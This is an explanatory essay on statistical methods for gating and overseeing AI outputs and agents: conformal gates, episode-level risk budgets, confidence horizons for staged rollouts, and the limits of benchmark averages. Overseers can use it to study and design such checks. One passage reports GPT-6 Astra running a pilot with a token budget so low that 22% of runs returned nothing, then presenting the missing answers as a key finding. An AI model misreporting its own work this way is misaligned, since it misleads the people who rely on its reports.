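With α = 5% and a stake that halves the capital at each failure, the capital reaches 20 after 116 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 27 to the number of successes needed. A larger stake reaches 20 after 59 successes, as many as a test with a fixed sample size needs, but a single failure then reduces the capital to zero permanently.

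Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use e-processes to decide which outputs to release. In their main example, a hospital has its own medical question-answering model, which it updates every week. Its contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail a rule-based check of dosages, contraindications and citations. Methods that only adjust their caution after each loss, such as Conformal Decision Theory, control a long-run average, so they don't rule out a cluster of errors in the hospital's first month.

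The method has the model answer each question five times and uses the agreement between the answers as a confidence score. Each of 15 possible thresholds has its own betting account, which counts only the answers that the threshold would release. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose account has reached the required level, and withholds everything if none has. With 15 accounts, it is more likely that one will reach that level by luck, so the level must be higher. Splitting a 5% error probability equally among the accounts would raise it from 20 to 300, which would take 220 successes in a row in the example above.

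The system begins by releasing nothing, so the check has to run on withheld answers too. If the result arrives before the release decision, a hospital could withhold every answer that fails without using this method, so the method is mainly useful when the check is too slow to inform that decision.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus a margin *at every moment*, provided the model's behaviour doesn't drift too much between restarts of the test. The margin shrinks roughly like 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released. With δ = 5% and constants left out, it is about 22 percentage points after 100 answers and about 2 points after 10,000. So the theorem offers the hospital little protection in the early period that worries it most. The bound also covers only the average over released answers, and doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

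The experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. In 480 simulated streams of questions from eight specialist benchmarks, the failure rate never went above the target. At the main settings, with targets between 5% and 25%, the method released about 53% of answers on average. It also had no violations in 100 runs on models that kept training between rounds. Khosravi and Huo also tested adversarial question orders in 160 streams across 16 settings. There were again no violations, but in nine of the 16 settings the method released no answers. This contradicts their claim that it avoids total refusal in every setting.

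### What no gate can achieve

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much any gate has to withhold. Let μ be the failure rate without a gate, α the highest acceptable rate among released outputs, and r the share released. Released outputs fail at a rate of at most α, and at worst every withheld output would have failed, so

μ ≤ αr + (1 − r).

Rearranging, the share withheld must be at least

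(μ − α)/(1 − α).

A model with an error rate of 24% must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% target, and one with an error rate of 42% must withhold at least 35.6%. No amount of calibration data changes this minimum. For the database agent's irreversible changes, with a failure rate of 25% and a limit of 1%, the minimum is about 24%, or five of the 20. Withholding only five requires a score that picks out exactly the five failures. If the score contains no information about failures, the overseer must withhold everything.

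Real scores were weak. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%, and the best method could certify a threshold in only 80 of them.

Kotte's other impossibility result applies when the overseer learns how an output turned out only if the gate released it, and conditions can change in any way. Then no procedure that sometimes releases outputs can guarantee a limit on the failure rate among released outputs at every moment. The overseer gets no feedback on withheld outputs, so it can't tell whether releasing has become safe or dangerous.

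Kotte calibrated gates on one dataset, then used them on another, where the models failed 40% to 84% of the time. Both a fixed threshold and one that adapted to feedback from released outputs missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. A monitor that also received the results of withheld outputs never missed it. On easier data, where the target was achievable, the monitor released 65% to 97% of outputs.

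Actions are harder to check than answers. A company can compare a withheld answer with a reference answer, but when a gate blocks a deletion, nobody finds out what the deletion would have done. The company could try the deletion on a copy of the database or ask an expert to judge it. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the result of that check, not harm that the check misses.

### From one step to a whole episode

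A limit on the risk of each step gives a much weaker limit over a whole episode. Twenty independent steps with a 1% risk each, as in the earlier example, give an 18.2% chance of at least one failure. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 1%, if the failures always happen together, to 20%, if they never do. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* explains that 20% is always a valid upper limit, because it is the sum of the risks, but 18.2% is valid only if each step's risk is at most 1% given that every earlier step went well. An ordinary conformal guarantee doesn't ensure that condition.

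The safe approach is to divide the episode's budget between the steps. With 0.05% for each of 20 steps, conformal risk control needs at least 1,999 past cases per step, even if none of them was harmful.

Measuring how often failures coincide can loosen these limits, but the gain may be small. The same paper reports results for a two-step system that detects network attacks and then identifies their type. Auditing both steps together gave a bound 13.7% tighter than adding the two steps' risks. When the auditor had only separate certificates for the steps and a limit on their overlap, the average improvement was 0.6%.

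Sun and colleagues divide a risk budget between language models that try a question in turn. A cheap model answers if it is confident enough, and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive one. Only one model's answer is accepted, so the total risk is exactly the sum of the models' separate risks. On three benchmarks, setting separate limits reduced accepted errors by 1.3 to 2 percentage points compared with a single limit on the whole system. However, the budget in that comparison was 45%, which is far too loose for most actions.

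It is usually better to calibrate on whole episodes from the start. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that conformal risk control still works if past and future episodes are exchangeable, even when the steps within an episode depend on each other. Calibrating this way correctly treats one step with an 18% risk and 20 independent steps with a 1% risk each as about equally dangerous.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can cause harm in every episode even when few of its steps are harmful. If an agent leaks a private file once in every 100-step episode, for example, only 1% of its steps are harmful. The paper's gate therefore records all the harm in an episode up to the point where it stops the agent. The researchers choose the gate's threshold so that the expected share of episodes with harm stays within the budget.

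The test used recorded runs of two small language models on AgentDojo, with 984 episodes for each model. A gate calibrated on the rate of harmful steps kept that rate within its budget, but in three of the four settings reported, harm occurred in 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of episodes, the same as with no gate. Gates calibrated on whole episodes kept average harm within every budget shown. At strict budgets they did so by stopping almost every episode, especially with one of the models. The step-calibrated gate also used only the current action, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibrating on episodes rather than steps.

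A gate also needs access to the relevant history. If it has only the outgoing emails, and the leaks look the same as the harmless ones, it has to block both at the same rate. If 13.3% of the emails are leaks and the limit is 1%, it must block about 92% of the harmless ones.

G-CARB therefore traces which earlier records feed into an outgoing action and passes only those to the scoring model. On AgentDojo, this roughly halved the scorer's input at budgets of 5% and 10%, and agents completed more tasks than when the scorer received the full history. A random selection of the same size did about as well, so the tracing may not have helped there. Tracing did help in artificial examples that Yu and colleagues designed to require it.

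With 492 calibration episodes, the lowest budget the method can certify is 1/493, or about 0.2%. This budget is again an average over the mix of episodes, so episodes with irreversible changes need their own calibration. Calibration also replays old runs, which works only if the gate doesn't affect the agent before stopping it. A gate that warns the agent and lets it try again changes what the agent does next, so the overseer has to collect new runs with that gate in place.

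## How much further operation does a clean record justify?

An overseer deciding whether to widen a rollout often has a record of runs without failures. Under a regret bound, that record gives no protection against a string of failures in the next runs. But it is evidence if the runs are independent and equally likely to fail.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

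(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The *rule of three* puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record.

A failure rate of 0.3% is well under the 1% limit used in earlier examples, but it still allows a 26% chance of at least one failure in the next 100 runs (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26) and a 95% chance in the next 1,000. If the overseer wants at most a 5% chance of any failure, the bound supports only about 17 more runs. Meeting that 5% limit generally requires a clean record about 58 times as long as the period ahead.

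### Hundreds of millions of miles

The rule of three demands the most evidence when failures are rare, and the worst failures usually are. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need

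3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. If deaths occur and the developer wants to estimate their rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches human drivers on injuries.

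A commercial service collects miles much faster than a test fleet. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had driven 56.7 million miles by January 2025. But most of that evidence comes after the decision to let the cars carry passengers, so that decision can't be based on it.

### Asking only about the next stage

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) suggests that a regulator deciding whether to allow a fleet to operate for one more year should ask whether the probability of no accident in that year is high enough. This is easier to answer than what the fleet's accident rate will be over its whole lifetime, which the regulator doesn't need to know for this decision. If the year passes without an accident, the regulator has more evidence for the next decision.

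This is a prospective guarantee for a rollout decision, because the act that the overseer is approving is the whole next stage. Unlike an average, "no mishap in the next stage" can't hide failures among the few actions that matter most. (A mishap is whatever event the overseer wants to avoid, such as a fatal crash or a permanent loss of data.)

With the rule of three alone, however, each stage could add only 1.7% to the record, so doubling it would take about 41 stages. To move faster, the overseer needs some other reason to trust the system.

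### Software that may have no faults

For conventional software, that reason can be the possibility that it has no dangerous faults at all. Engineers who check an aircraft's software study its requirements, design and code. This work doesn't measure a failure rate, but it can make them confident that there is nothing to fail. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turn that confidence into a prediction. Let f be the probability that the software is free of faults that could cause the failure in question, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have such faults. The probability of surviving n flights is then

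f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. With f = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the software has about a 94% chance of completing 1,000 flights without failure, and a 90% chance of completing a million. If the software were certain to have faults, with the same q, these chances would be 37% and practically zero.

Rushby and colleagues use the formula to explain how aircraft certification can work. The rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which can mean 100 million flights or more. Flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. They argue that certifiers at first need confidence only about perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports another six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

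This account is a reconstruction of what certifiers do, and Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to test whether it works numerically and whether certifiers find it plausible. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) notes that new aircraft types usually enter service gradually, but that formal certification does not include this gradual start.

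### Assuming the worst about everything else

The formula needs a value for q, which nobody knows. The textbook solution is Bayesian inference, in which the assessor gives every possible failure rate a *prior* probability and updates it as results come in. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can choose these priors well. People who estimate probabilities accurately, such as weather forecasters, make many predictions and soon learn the results, but experts on safety-critical software see few products and seldom learn their true failure rates.

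An assessor can also easily choose a prior that looks cautious but leads to overconfidence. Suppose the assessor assumes that, if the software has faults, every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Faulty software would then fail half the time on average, so a few successes would make the assessor almost certain that the software has no faults.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor only for beliefs that the evidence can support, and assumes the worst about the rest. In the simplest version, the assessor supplies only f. After n clean runs, the probability of m more is

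[f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ],

and the method uses whichever q makes this smallest. A very high q is not the worst case, because the clean record has already made it implausible. A very low q isn't either, because the next m runs would probably go well. With f = 0.82 and 1,000 runs both behind and ahead, the worst q is about 0.074%, or one failure in roughly 1,350 runs. Faulty software of this kind would have a 47.5% chance of passing the first 1,000 runs and a 22.6% chance of passing all 2,000. The probability of 1,000 more clean runs is therefore

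(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.226)/(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475) ≈ 95%.

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other distribution of failure rates with the same f gives a lower figure.

Only the ratio between future and past operation matters, not the number of runs. Bishop and colleagues call the amount of further operation for which the required probability still holds the *confidence horizon*, and write it as k times the past operation. For a 95% probability of no mishap, they give these values:

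| Confidence horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed that the failure probability is zero |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |

An assessor with a prior confidence f of 0.92 can look five times as far ahead as one with 0.82. The result is therefore very sensitive to a number that the assessor has to judge. If the assessor sets f at 0.92 when the evidence supports only 0.5, the probability of completing five times the past operation without failure could be as low as 65% instead of 95%.

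Even expensive, carefully checked systems have had serious faults, which is a reason to be modest about f. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

It is hard to defend a substantial chance that a complex system built on machine learning will never fail. Bishop and colleagues suggest either applying the method to a simple safety monitor that can override the complex system, or replacing "zero" with a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% probability of no mishap during testing. That supports a horizon of k = 3, so the developer can run one car in the first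 month, three in the second and nine in the third. After these 13 car-months without a mishap, the horizon is 39 more car-months, or about 4.3 months with nine cars. Treating that accident rate as zero is a good approximation for about the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres, because the rate would contribute only about 1% to the risk.

### A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster

The horizon is an amount of operation, but overseers plan in months and years. If a fleet stays the same size, a year of clean operation with k = 5 supports five more years. A growing fleet completes that much operation sooner.

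Suppose a factory adds r vehicles a year and each vehicle drives the same amount, counted as one unit a year. After t years the fleet has rt vehicles and has accumulated rt²/2 units. If the horizon ends h years later, total operation by then must be k + 1 times the past amount:

r(t + h)²/2 = (k + 1) × rt²/2, so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

With k = 5, the horizon is about 1.45 times the elapsed time instead of 5 times. With k = 1, it is about 0.41 times the elapsed time. The production rate r cancels out, so a large factory and a small one have the same horizon in years, as long as neither changes its rate.

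An increase in the production rate shortens the horizon immediately. With k = 5 and five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the manufacturer then opens a second identical factory, the horizon drops to 5.8 years, because the same amount of future operation is divided among more vehicles. If production instead increases fourfold, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three more years to recover.

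The drop is largest when a small pilot turns into mass production. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate for two years in a restricted environment, such as a mine. With k = 5, this supports ten more years for those five vehicles. If production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about 10 months. If it starts at three a month and rises to ten a month after a year, the horizon stays above 15 months. So an overseer who wants at least a year's warning can work out in advance how quickly the fleet may grow.

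### A staged rollout of the database agent

The database agent has failed five times in 1,000 changes, so its failure probability is not zero. But a company could put a small conventional program between the agent and the database. Before any irreversible change, this guard saves a copy of the affected data, checks that the copy can be restored, and blocks the change if the check fails. The agent will still make mistakes, but a mishap now means permanent data loss, which can happen only if the guard is faulty. The guard is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly.

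Suppose the company has made 1,000 changes with the guard in place and has lost nothing. It wants a 95% probability of no mishap in each stage. The size of the next stage depends on how confident the engineers were in the guard beforehand:

| Stage | Next stage with 82% prior confidence | Next stage with 92% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 changes | 5,000 changes |
| 2 | 2,000 | 30,000 |
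| 3 | 4,000 | 180,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 1,080,000 |

At 82% the total record doubles with every stage, and at 92% it grows sixfold.

A 5% risk may be acceptable for one stage, but the company plans several. With 82% prior confidence, the chance of a mishap over the first five stages is at most about 16%. This is less than five times 5% because the failure rate that makes a mishap most likely in one stage isn't the one that makes it most likely in the next. However many stages follow, the total can't exceed 18%, the original probability that the guard had a fault. If each change is worth 1, the first stage is worth about 1,000, so at a 5% risk it breaks even when the harm from a permanent loss of data is about 20,000 in the same units.

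The company also has to watch how quickly the agent gets through each stage. If the agent makes 1,000 changes a month on each database, the first stage at 82% lasts a month with one database and three days with ten. A lost record may go unnoticed for weeks, so the company should count a change as clean only when it is old enough for somebody to have noticed a loss.

The mix of changes also matters. Only about 20 of the first 1,000 changes were irreversible, so the guard has acted only about 20 times. If the mix stays the same, the horizon at 82% is still 1,000 changes, because the next 1,000 will also include about 20 irreversible ones. But if the next stage consists entirely of deletions, the horizon falls to 20 changes. The calculation also assumes that the guard stays the same, and an update normally restarts the count unless someone can show that the new version is no worse.

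The argument no longer works if the guard loses data even once, because the probability that it has no faults falls to zero and the worst-case assumption then allows it to fail almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers normally respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product and looking for the fault. Popov considers the method too brittle to be useful. In his example, two accidents in 500 miles made its predictions "massively conservative".

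An overseer who starts with more detailed beliefs about the failure rate can continue after a failure, but has to collect far more data. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many runs it takes to reach a 99% probability that the next 46 will all succeed. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, 4,602 clean runs are enough. If the overseer accepts only a few broad features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, it takes between 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs. With one failure, it takes between 52,000 and 63,000 runs, and with two, between 76,000 and 86,000.

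### Who bears the risk while the record grows?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, rejects this way of building confidence on public roads. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture summary, Koopman argues that using clean test miles to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk. Koopman makes the same objection to phased deployment and to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", the kind of claim f expresses. Koopman's slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that road testing without a safety driver is unsafe and that accumulating clean miles doesn't fix this.

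Early miles are weak evidence of safety. A car that kills people at 100 times the human rate would have about a 90% chance of driving its first 100,000 miles without a death. Keeping the fleet small limits total deaths, but each mile driven near a pedestrian is just as dangerous as it would be in a large fleet.

Bishop and colleagues' method keeps the risk of each stage within a chosen level. They don't claim that a clean start proves a car safe, but they regard gradual deployment as the only sure way to gather enough evidence. The disagreement is largely about who chooses the level of risk. A company that tests a guard on its own database risks its own data, but pedestrians haven't agreed to a 5% chance of a fatal crash in the next stage, even if the 5% is calculated correctly.

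Koopman proposes extending the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, instead of the mileage. Before each expansion, the developer would have to show why the system should be safe in the new conditions. Operation would then test the argument's assumptions. Bishop and colleagues describe related work by Koopman that relies partly on *leading indicators*, such as near misses and handovers to a human driver. If the argument assumes that the car always detects cyclists, one undetected cyclist is a reason to stop, even if nobody was hurt and the trip would count as clean mileage.

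A better argument also helps at the very start, when there is no record at all. Suppose engineers have proved that the chance of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight, but are only 90% confident in the proof. If the proof is wrong, the chance could be as high as 1. Bishop and colleagues point out that the risk of the first flight could then be

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10%.

They recommend adding a backup argument for a weaker claim that is easier to support. If this second argument established beyond doubt that the risk is at most one in 1,000 even when the main proof does not hold, the risk of the first flight would fall to about 0.01%. Getting the same reduction from a record of clean flights would require first making those flights at the higher risk.

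The two approaches are more compatible than Koopman's objection suggests, because the value of f must also come from an argument about the system. It makes sense for an overseer responsible for other people's safety to make that argument strong enough to justify the first stage, then use the confidence horizon to limit how fast operation grows.

### When a longer record is less convincing

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) considered three assessors who each allowed a 5% chance that this assumption is wrong and that successes and failures come in clusters. The assessors were between 60% and 83% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, a target from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. As clean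 tests accumulated, their worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. If the assessors had assumed independence, it would have kept rising towards certainty.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are three possible explanations for a clean record, and the target is again one failure in 10,000:

- The system fails once in 20,000 uses and the tests are independent (90% likely beforehand).
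- The system fails once in 1,000 uses and the tests are independent (5%).
- The system fails once in 1,000 uses, but the tests all succeed or fail together, so passing one means passing all of them (5%).

Confidence that the system meets the target starts at 90%. It rises to about 94% after 3,000 clean tests, because an unreliable system would probably have failed an independent test by then. It then falls to 87% after 20,000 clean tests and 11% after 100,000. Even the reliable system would be expected to fail about five times in 100,000 tests, so a perfect record that long is more likely to mean something is wrong with the tests.

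Salako and Zhao mention that this can happen when the tests are unusually easy or when the checking procedure misses failures. The database agent's 100,000 clean changes, for example, might all be variations of the same address update, or nobody may have compared the results with what the customers asked for.

The effect should be much weaker if the system could plausibly have no faults, since a faultless system also produces a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results that support this. It is another reason to build the rollout around a simple guard rather than the agent itself.

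Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few. A few isolated failures suggest that the tests can catch problems and that failures don't all occur together. It also finds that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing in the long run, because favourable results eventually lower that confidence. An overseer looking at a long perfect record can check the tests directly by planting some changes known to be wrong and counting how many the tests catch.

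## Can a benchmark average support a decision to deploy?

A company that has never run an agent has no operating record to extrapolate from, but it can usually find a benchmark score for it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and the score is the average mark.

The Remote Labor Index, one of the more realistic benchmarks, gives agents freelance projects that clients once paid people to do and measures how often judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

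### What the error bar covers

A score of this kind estimates the mean success rate over all the tasks that the testers might have sampled. If they sampled n tasks independently and the agent succeeded on a share p of them, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so the standard error of Fable 5.2's 41.3% score is √(0.413 × 0.587/240), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% error bar extends about two standard errors either way, from 35% to 48%. The 20-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is nearly five times its own standard error, so luck in the choice of projects is unlikely to explain it.

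A client with one project to hand over learns much less from the score. Even if the benchmark had a million projects, shrinking the error bar to a tenth of a percentage point, the client wouldn't know whether this project will succeed, or even whether the outcome is fixed in advance. Perhaps every project has a 41.3% chance of success. Or perhaps the agent always succeeds on 41.3% of projects and always fails on the rest, in which case a client who could recognise the projects it succeeds on would need no guarantee. With one attempt per project, both possibilities produce the same score and error bar, so testers can tell them apart only by running each project several times.

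The formula also assumes that results are independent, but similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that can't edit video will fail most of the video projects. If tasks come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same cluster, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 240 projects come from 23 fields, or about 10 per field. With an assumed ρ of 0.2, the factor is about 2.9. The 240 projects then carry as much information as 83 independent ones, and the error bar widens from 6 to about 11 points either way.

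Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to match the sampling unit to what the claim is meant to generalise over. The unit is the project if the claim is about more projects from the same 23 fields, but it is the field if the claim is about projects in new fields, which leaves a sample of only 23. Repeated runs of one task don't count as new tasks, so five attempts at each of 240 projects don't make a sample of 1,200.

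### Tasks outside the sample

A benchmark's error bar doesn't cover kinds of tasks that the testers would never have sampled, and most kinds of work are in that group. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the tasks in an official list of 923 American occupations. Only 208 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. Coverage is good in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and poor among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps, since it recruits experts to help train and test AI models, but five prompts is a low threshold for coverage. An agent that passes all five could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

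Even when a benchmark includes the right kinds of tasks, it may include them in the wrong proportions. An agent that succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 40% of difficult ones scores 67.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. At a company where 90% of the tasks are difficult, its success rate would be 45.5%.

The same reweighting can reverse a ranking. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the next generation of models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks from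 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but was weak at software engineering. In either case, a software company that bought the overall winner would have paid for abilities it doesn't use.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, and the index was a poor guide to how they performed there. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of items met on the rubric that a human employee's work would have to satisfy (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

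The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. Yet the two models roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The two results are compatible because they measure different work. Hong and colleagues say that benchmarks tend to use easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context, use tools and exercise judgement. People grade the results by hand, which makes the tasks slow to run, so there are few of them. If the difference between the two models varied by about 20 points from task to task, the gap measured on 11 tasks would have an error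 bar of about 13 points. Fable 5.2 would still be ahead, but by anything from 4 to 30 points. The tasks also come from one research organisation, so a law firm has no particular reason to expect the same gap.

An average of 82% with no task passed also shows that a rubric average can mislead someone deciding whether to deploy a system. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget (a limit on output length) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. A report like that might satisfy most rubric items, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it.

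Epoch did decide to automate one step, but it didn't base that decision on the average. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation and partly automated it in its daily work. "No task passed" therefore describes a set from which Epoch had already removed a task that a model could do. The model's record on one narrow kind of task justified the decision, together with staff who can tell at a glance whether a chart is acceptable.

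### Predicting the next task

Benchmark results record which tasks an agent failed, a detail that their average omits. A second model, sometimes called an *assessor*, can learn from those records to estimate the agent's chance of success on an untried task.

One way to build an assessor comes from the theory of school examinations. It gives the agent an ability θ and each task a demand d on the same scale, and sets

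P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d)).

An agent with an ability of 3 has an 88% chance of success on a task with a demand of 1, a 50% chance at 3 and a 12% chance at 5. On a benchmark with equal numbers of the three, it would average 50%, which matches its chance of success only on tasks with a demand of 3. People or models can rate a task's demand from its description, so the overseer can estimate the agent's chance of success before it starts. A more detailed version uses separate scales, such as specialist knowledge or the number of steps, and compares the agent's abilities with the task's demands across them.

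With this formula, a 99% chance of success requires an ability 4.6 units above the demand, since ln 99 ≈ 4.6. The agent in the example would qualify only for tasks with a demand below −1.6, far easier than anything on its benchmark. The testers collected no results for tasks that easy, so the estimate there depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The scales can also leave out whatever causes a failure. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget was careless, and a rating of the experiment's difficulty would probably not have predicted it.

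An overseer can also ask the agent to forecast its own success. Kaddour and colleagues found that untrained forecasts were poor on software tasks. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it or hand it to a stronger model. To find out which questions a model could answer, they let it try each one five times. They counted a maths question as solvable if any attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

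They scored the choices with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always makes the same choice scores at most 0.5. Before training, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.74. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, they scored between 0.57 and 0.89, with consistently higher scores in maths than in science. The models remained about as good at solving the questions as before, whereas some of the other training methods badly damaged this ability, which the models were supposed to be assessing.

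One comparison shows that a model can estimate its average ability well and still misjudge which questions it can solve. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on explanations from a stronger model chose to answer 82.4% of the maths questions and could solve 81.8% of them, so its overall estimate of its own ability was nearly perfect. Yet only 79.0% of its choices about whether to answer were right, compared with the 81.8% it would have achieved by answering everything. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the right choice 87.8% of the time.

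Yang and colleagues also found that the skill transferred to subjects and datasets outside the training data. But these questions all had checkable answers, and a maths question counted as "solvable" with one success in five tries, whereas a user normally sees one try. Transfer can also fail, as it did for most of Kotte's gates on a new dataset. An assessor's forecast is prospective in form because it is about the next case, but the evidence for its accuracy is another average over past cases.

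### Measuring the agent and its reviewers together

A company rarely has to choose between an unsupervised agent and no agent. It can have people review some of the work, and then what it needs to know is how reliable the whole arrangement is. *READY or Not* proposes a test of exactly that. READY stands for "reliable enterprise agent deployment", and the method has three steps:

1. Run the agent on a sample of real cases, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
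2. On half of the cases, find the cheapest review rule that meets a reliability target with some margin. In the main study, the rule sends a case to a person if the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold.
3. Freeze the rule and test it on the other half. The arrangement qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability is at or above the target.

If the agent's work goes through without review in a share c of cases and is right in a share a of those, and reviewers get a share h of the remaining cases right, then reliability is

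R = ca + (1 − c)h.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 clinical audits with 16 agent systems. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that the data are missing or medically ambiguous. No clinicians took part, so the study assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time. These are the results for five of the systems with a target of 76%:

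| System | Right without review, first half | Cases sent to review, second half | Reliability with review | 95% lower bound | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |
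| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differ in accuracy by one case out of 375, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence is a better guide to its errors. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, this figure ranged from 56% to 71% and had almost no relation to accuracy, so a buyer can't infer it from an accuracy leaderboard.

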